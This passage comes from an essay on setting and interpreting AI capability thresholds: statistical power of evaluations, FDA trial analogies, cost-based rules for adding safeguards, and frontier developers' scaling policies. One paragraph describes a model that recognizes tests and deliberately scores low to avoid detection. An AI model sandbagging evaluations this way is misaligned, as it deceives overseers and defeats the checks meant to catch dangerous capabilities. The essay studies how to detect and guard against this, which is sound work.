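The AI equivalent of the FDA's rule is to require two scores below the line before clearing a model, so that either crossing counts. In the example, this cuts the chance of missing B to 2% but raises false alarms for A to 29%. An AI developer could easily copy the FDA's rule the wrong way round by requiring two crossings. Requiring two positive drug trials makes release harder because a positive trial helps the company sell its product, but a crossing restricts an AI model, so requiring two would make release easier.

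In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced that one trial plus other confirming evidence, instead of two trials, would normally be enough for approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They argued that scientists now know much more about how drugs work, so a second trial is only one of many ways to check a result. They also cited the cost of a pivotal trial, which they put at $30 million to $150 million. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

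In practice, the change had begun earlier. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance still described two trials as more convincing than one. The 2026 draft drops this comparison, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *FDA revises draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness*.

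Under the new approach, the FDA still generally expects a single trial to be highly persuasive or to have strong support from related trials. It also expects companies to choose their main analysis in advance, correct for multiple comparisons and make the trial large enough. If earlier evidence gives little reason to think that a drug works, the agency may require a stricter significance level, because a larger share of positive results for such drugs will be false.

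An AI developer could apply the same reasoning when clearing a model. If its previous models were close to the danger threshold, the new one has a good chance of being past it, so the developer should hold a reassuring score to a stricter standard. A single short test with unknown power would not meet any of the FDA's criteria for highly persuasive evidence.

Statisticians at Berry Consultants, which designs trials, also prefer one large study to two identical small ones. In *The rumored shift to a one trial standard for FDA substantial evidence*, they calculate that a single trial with a significance cutoff of 0.000625 gives the same protection against chance results as two ordinary trials, with about 20% fewer patients. As with the pooled test of 200 tasks, the gain comes from using all the data at once, and it disappears if the developer pools the data without adjusting the cutoff.

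### Objections from practice

Many developers would say they can't get 270 good tasks. OpenAI's test based on its own research problems has only 20. Running tasks often costs less than building them. On AISI's Zero Energy network, 270 runs would cost about $45,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. But AISI spent five months building that network, and 270 runs on it wouldn't be 270 independent tasks. Writing variations on existing tasks helps less than it seems to, because variations of the same task aren't fully independent either.

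A power rule would mainly change what a developer can conclude from tests like these. The developer could still use the 20 tasks to detect a very capable model, but couldn't claim that a score slightly below the threshold rules anything out. Sharing tasks between companies, or having a government body keep a common hidden set, would spread the cost. Early stopping would also help, since a test that ends after 130 tasks leaves the rest unseen for the next model.

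Time is harder to find. Bova and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to keep testing short and predictable, because being first to release a model brings large rewards. A company could lose its lead during a three-week retest. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building and sealing the second set of tasks before the model exists, and by running most tests on several machines at once. Laboratory studies with people can't go much faster, and if a rule required two of them for every model, the results would probably arrive after the model was out of date.

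A model that recognizes tests and deliberately does badly is a more serious problem. If B held its average down to 55%, its results would look the same as A's. The developer would catch it 2.5% of the time if two tests both had to cross the threshold, and 29% of the time if one was enough. As with weak prompting, a longer test would make a miss more likely. Power calculations assume that the model is performing as well as it can, so testers have to establish that separately, for example by comparing its performance on tests with its performance in ordinary use.

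Repetition also leaves other biases in place. In 1998, when the FDA still expected two trials of a drug, it noted that an exact repeat may contain the same hidden fault as the original, so a second study with a different design can be more convincing. Prasad and Makary similarly argue against relying on the number of trials, since even four badly designed studies can give the wrong answer. In AI testing, the fault is often outside the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed evidence on AI systems that write software and found that many apparent model failures came from the tools and environment around the model.

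This is a good reason to vary the second test, but not to skip it. A developer could give the new tasks to a different team, with its own prompts, tools and graders. The developer would then need to know whether luck could explain any difference between the two teams' scores. If each team uses 100 tasks, scores around 60% can easily differ by up to 14 points through luck alone. With 270 tasks each, luck can easily produce a difference of up to about 8 points, so a 10-point gap would be a reason to look for a fault in one of the tests.

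## How strongly to respond to an uncertain crossing

A retest takes time, and the developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Some doubt usually remains even after the retest. The right response depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means putting safeguards on a tolerable model. Let M be the cost of a miss, which is how much worse things turn out if a dangerous model lacks the safeguards than if it has them. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of pM. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

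p > F/(F + M).

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* gives the same rule for approving a factory process, using the costs of rejecting a good process and accepting a bad one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses the rule in odds. If a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to L.

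Suppose one new model in five is like B and the rest are like A. Before any test, the odds that a model is like B are 1 to 4, or 0.25. B crosses the 60% line 5.4 times as often as A, so a crossing multiplies the odds by 5.4, to about 1.35, a probability of 58%. B scores below the line 0.17 times as often as A, so a score below it multiplies the odds by 0.17. Each further test on fresh tasks multiplies the odds again.

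| Results so far | Probability that the model is like B | If a miss costs 3 times as much (cutoff 25%) | 10 times (cutoff 9%) | 100 times (cutoff 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 20% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| One crossing | 58% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Two crossings | 88% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| One crossing, one score below | 19% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
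| One score below | 4% | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Two scores below | 0.8% | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a single score below the line after a crossing doesn't justify releasing the model without safeguards. The two results nearly cancel out, so the developer has about as much reason to think the model is dangerous as it had before testing. It should lift the safeguards only if it would have been willing to release the model without them at that point.

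The 20% figure is an assumption, but it often makes little difference after a crossing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a crossing justifies safeguards as long as at least about 2% of new models are like B. The assumption matters more when a model scores below the line. If half of new models were like B, such a model would still have a 15% chance of being like B, and would need safeguards.

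A developer usually knows the exact score, which is more informative than the fact that the model crossed. A score of exactly 60% leaves the probability at about 20%, while a score of 70% raises it to about 94%. So each cost ratio has its own score line. For the 100-task test and the 20% assumption, the lines are:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability cutoff | Lowest score that justifies safeguards |
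| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 50% | 64% |
| 3 times | 25% | 61% |
| 10 times | 9% | 58% |
| 100 times | 1% | 53% |

Any score line therefore implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the developer never thought about it. In this example, a line at 60% makes sense if a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. A rule-out standard, which clears a model only at about 52% or lower, makes sense if a miss is about 100 times as bad. A developer who acted only on statistically significant crossings, at 68% or more, would be treating a false alarm as about seven times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend.

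If the cutoff is very low and the dangerous behavior is rare, testing may never bring the probability of danger below the cutoff. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a test meant to distinguish a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of the worse model fall by only 23%. A 20% probability would drop to 16%, and getting it below 1% would take about 6,400 harmless results. A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than a longer test. If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack divides the odds of danger by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

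Real evidence is also more varied than a pair of scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining it in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others. A developer could include test scores, expert opinions and reports of real attacks, and would get a probability to compare with the cutoff. But many of the links would rest on judgement. The network also has to account for tests that share tasks or a grader, or it will count the same luck twice.

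The costs are harder to estimate than the probability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million whether or not a model is dangerous, and would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point if it is. That reduction is worth $1 billion, so the safeguards are worthwhile if the model has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of doing $100 billion in damage, but expects that people will have to make judgement calls about how likely they are.

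A developer also has to consider different dangers together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies' frameworks tend to assess each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. If a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous in each of five unrelated areas, it has an 18% chance of being dangerous in at least one. Stronger security for the model's weights would help with all five, so a developer could be right to add it even if no single danger justified it.

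### The same response every time

One answer is to apply the same safeguards after every crossing, however uncertain the result. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that public bodies using AI let preset triggers activate restrictions automatically where uncertainty is high. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, prefer a yes-or-no trigger for their lowest cyber threshold, partly because it is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. None of these sources discusses lucky scores in detail, so the case for treating a lucky crossing like any other goes beyond their arguments.

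Karnofsky made the general argument for firm commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company that knows which safeguards it will need can hire people and build those safeguards in time. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can also agree on a commitment, because those who think it is far off expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. That compromise breaks down if the company can reconsider the commitment when a model crosses a threshold. By then the model is nearly ready to sell, and the company has the most reason to decide that the score was a fluke.

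The cost rule also sometimes supports responding to every crossing in the same way. If a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, every score of 58% or more in the example justifies safeguards. A developer would then gain nothing by sorting crossings into certain and uncertain ones, and might sort them wrongly.

A fixed and expensive response can make a developer reluctant to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A developer that chooses the tests and interprets the results therefore still has discretion, even when the response is fixed.

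The commitments were also less firm than they looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the rewrite, Karnofsky notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust, because the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Both points favor outside enforcement, because a company can drop its own rule when it becomes hard to follow, which is when the rule is most needed.

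### Confirming first

A developer could instead treat a crossing as a reason to test further, and add safeguards only if those tests confirm it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, come closest to this approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which distinguishes preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings of risk.

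In the study, 527 people with little or no relevant training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only the internet, another had a pre-release AI model from the start, and a third made a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. A substantial effect was confirmed only if the same rating was higher for new plans made with the model than for those made without it, and higher for revised plans than for the originals. Each improvement also had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and at least 10% of the rating scale.

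Only the radiological results met this standard. But experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, depending on the type of weapon, so a developer that acted on these ratings alone would have added safeguards for all four types. Much of that instruction may have added little to what people could find online. Waiting for confirmation would have spared legitimate users in the other three fields some unnecessary restrictions.

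Trust may be another reason to confirm a crossing before raising the alarm, although Gupta and colleagues don't make this argument. When one new model in five is like B, 42% of crossings come from models like A. If a developer raises the alarm at every crossing and often has to withdraw it, staff and governments may stop taking alarms seriously, including the correct ones. A developer that confirms a result first has a better chance of persuading others to act.

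Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead people to systematically neglect some risks. They cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples of how calls for more evidence can delay regulation. They are writing about governments, but an AI company that waits for confirmation before restricting its own product has a similar conflict of interest.

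A demanding standard also misses real effects. If a model's true effect on some rating is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured effect will reach 10% only about half the time in one comparison, and less often in both comparisons.

Confirming first is much safer if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Amazon ran its study before release and added protections where results approached the standard as well as where they met it. It then tested the improved model, which no longer exceeded the limits. The significance filter could account for some of that improvement, and testing the old and new versions side by side on fresh scenarios would show how much was real.

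### Acting at once and adjusting later

Many developers apply safeguards while the result is uncertain, then confirm or lift them after more testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers applied safeguards in 2025 when their models set off early warnings or they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic called its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action".

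The cost rule strongly supports such a provisional response. Suppose M and F both build up steadily while people use the model. Each week without safeguards then risks a week's share of M, and each week with them risks a week's share of F. The ratio of these shares is the same for a week as for a year, so the developer should use safeguards in any week when the current probability of danger is above the cutoff, even if a retest is pending.

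The same arithmetic shows when to lift the precautions. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a model that has crossed the line once needs two scores below it on fresh tasks, which lower the probability that the model is really over the line to 4%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the model needs three such scores, which lower the probability to 0.7%. Using the exact scores would be more efficient than counting only which side of the line each one falls on. A developer could write such a rule before the first test.

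Without a rule for when to remove provisional safeguards, a developer may keep them forever or drop them when they become inconvenient. Keeping them forever can be the right choice if missing a real danger would be so harmful that the developer may never get enough evidence to justify removing them. But without a rule, users can't tell whether the developer has weighed the evidence or never returned to the question.

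A provisional response also makes it harder to hold a company to its commitments. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached a safety level differs from one that the company treats as if it had, and wondered whether the distinction meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. A company that never says whether a model has crossed a threshold can get credit for caution while avoiding duties that apply only to a confirmed crossing. To prevent this, its framework would have to specify which duties begin with the provisional decision.

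### What decides between them

The argument for acting at once is weaker when a safeguard is expensive to start or hard to undo. A developer can switch off a content filter in a day, but can't recover the months lost by cancelling a training run. In the second case, a short retest before acting may be worth the risk, especially if access to the model is tightly restricted in the meantime.

Releasing a model can be irreversible. Once a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back if later tests show that the model is dangerous. A developer with an uncertain crossing could reasonably offer the model through its own service with a filter, but withhold the weights until it resolves the doubt.

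The time needed for confirmation also matters. Running a second set of tasks may take days, but a laboratory study may finish too late to help. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model reaches if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months. The three-month condition would screen out a brief fluke, but unless the developer acted on an early estimate, the threshold would not apply until very fast progress had continued for three months.

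A company that restricts a model needlessly loses sales, and its customers lose a useful tool, but most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm overall as a false alarm, and the company would bear all the harm from a false alarm but only 5% of the harm from a miss. For the company, a miss is then only half as bad as a false alarm, so its own cutoff is 67% instead of 9%. After one crossing, the probability is 58%, so releasing the model without safeguards would be in the company's interest but not in everyone else's.

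It matters who controls the retest, because a developer that chooses the tasks, the date and the number of attempts can affect the result without falsifying anything. Karnofsky argues in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment that commitments will depend in the long run on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. Until then, a developer could give an outside tester the second set of tasks and agree that the safeguards stay in place if the retest is late or unclear. Delay would then hurt the developer, which is the party able to prevent it.

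### A content filter and a halt to development

Some safeguards have much larger drawbacks than others. The filter that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 has relatively small ones. In tests described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, it made the model's restrictions substantially harder to get around and needed only moderate extra computing power, though it may sometimes block legitimate questions. A halt to development would delay every use of the model, including the harmless ones.

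Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. A filter costs 1 unit and prevents 60 units of that harm. A halt costs 30 units and prevents all of it. The expected total costs are:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | No safeguards | Filter | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (one score below the line) | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 58% (one crossing) | 58 | 24 | 30 |
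| 88% (two crossings) | 88 | 36 | 30 |

The filter is worth having when the probability is above about 1.7%, but the halt is better than the filter only above about 73%. With these numbers, a developer should add the filter after one crossing, when the result is still uncertain, and halt after two, when it is well supported.

If the developer had no filter, the halt would be worthwhile at any probability above 30%, and a single crossing would justify it. A developer with an easy safeguard ready can therefore put off a drastic decision until it knows more. Karnofsky similarly argues that companies can adopt quick, easy measures as soon as a risk seems "even somewhat plausible", and should save formal commitments for measures that are burdensome or take long preparation.

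These figures apply only if the filter addresses the danger in question. A filter on users' requests doesn't protect against somebody who steals the weights, or against a model that does harm inside the company during training. If those are the main dangers, the developer may have to restrict access or pause at a much lower probability.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, the threshold for novel biological weapons, but still added protections against them. A 2026 proposal would turn such decisions into rules by adding warning levels between the existing biological thresholds.

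The proposal starts from an imbalance in how much evidence each conclusion needs. A company needs evidence that a model can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon to conclude that it has reached CB-2, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so there will nearly always be such a step. Companies may still add protections, but they haven't committed in advance to doing so in these cases.

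A warning level would depend on measurements such as how long people take to complete a difficult step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. If the level were reached, the company would have to add protections it had chosen in advance or justify not adding them. Under the proposal, specialists would choose the actual levels.

This would fix the imbalance, but the measurements would still be noisy. Anterola and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold was 2. Both figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so the difference may be due to chance. A warning level of 1.9 would still have applied only to Claude Opus 4.5.

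### Thresholds derived from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues suggest basing thresholds on the harm a model is likely to cause. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They compare the total with and without AI, then adjust the difference for how widely people can use the model.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that, for a model as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, unrestricted public access through the company's service would add about $68 billion a year in harm. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted access. These estimates are rough, because the calculation starts from $500 billion a year in existing cyber harm, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and because the researchers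 chose many of the other numbers themselves. They are more confident that the harm added by public access would exceed $1 billion a year, which holds across that whole range.

The approach suits uncertain results because expected harm rises gradually with a model's chance of success, so access should tighten gradually too, rather than change suddenly at a threshold. But it supplies only part of what the cost rule needs. Anterola and colleagues set the benefits to defenders at zero, so they estimate the harm from a dangerous model but not the cost of restricting it. They acknowledge this gap and show that about $18 billion in harm would remain even if defensive AI cancelled out all the low-skill attacks.

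For their actual triggers, they go back to thresholds. The lowest of their cyber levels applies when a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on "a single noisy draw", they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but it is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 5% success rate would therefore trigger the safeguards in 40% of ten-attempt tests.

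That is reasonable if the level is meant to catch any ability to complete the attack, since one genuine success proves it. The main problem is then the misses, which more attempts would reduce but a higher bar would increase. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would get fewer than three about two thirds of the time.

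For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set such a threshold yet. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record to check estimates against, and no existing test is at once hard enough, widely validated and broad enough to cover the whole process. They describe a possible future threshold, for which experts would estimate how much a model helps at the hardest stages and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the results was above some limit, such as a doubling of an attacker's chance of success.

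This means acting when there is more than a 10% chance that the true effect is above the limit. By the cost rule, a 10% cutoff is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anterola and colleagues don't give that justification, but a regulator could use the rule to choose the percentile, and people who disagreed could argue about how much worse a miss is.

### Whether extra levels help

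Adding levels creates more thresholds that a model can cross by chance, but each crossing has a smaller effect. Compare two rules for a 100-task test. Under the first, a score of 60% or more requires four units of safeguards. Under the second, scores of 54%, 58%, 62% and 66% each add one unit. Suppose a developer tests two models that both have a true score of 60%.

With a single line, the two models get different safeguards half the time. When they do, the difference is four units, so the average difference is two. With four lines, they get different safeguards 77% of the time, but the average difference is only 1.3 units, and one model gets all the safeguards while the other gets none only about 2% of the time. With 400 tasks, the average difference falls to 0.7 units under the four-line rule but stays at two under the single line.

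Extra levels help most near the original line. For two models like A, with true scores of 55%, the average difference in response is about 1.1 units under either rule. Under the single line, both models usually get the same response, but occasionally one gets the full response and the other gets none. Extra levels are still better for models like A if one large mistake does more harm than several small ones, as it might if a company had to withdraw a product.

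When the levels are based on different tests, every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Any proposal that uses several tests therefore has to specify how many levels a model must cross before the company acts.

A developer can limit the damage from chance crossings by having its lowest thresholds trigger more testing instead of restrictions. Anthropic did this in October 2024 when it turned one threshold, for AI systems that can act autonomously, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it prompted more tests and faster work on safeguards, but no longer required the safeguards themselves. In its current policy, the company also suggests that it may be sensible to set earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with lighter protections. With too many checkpoints, though, a company could end up testing often but superficially, as Anthropic did on its old three-month schedule.
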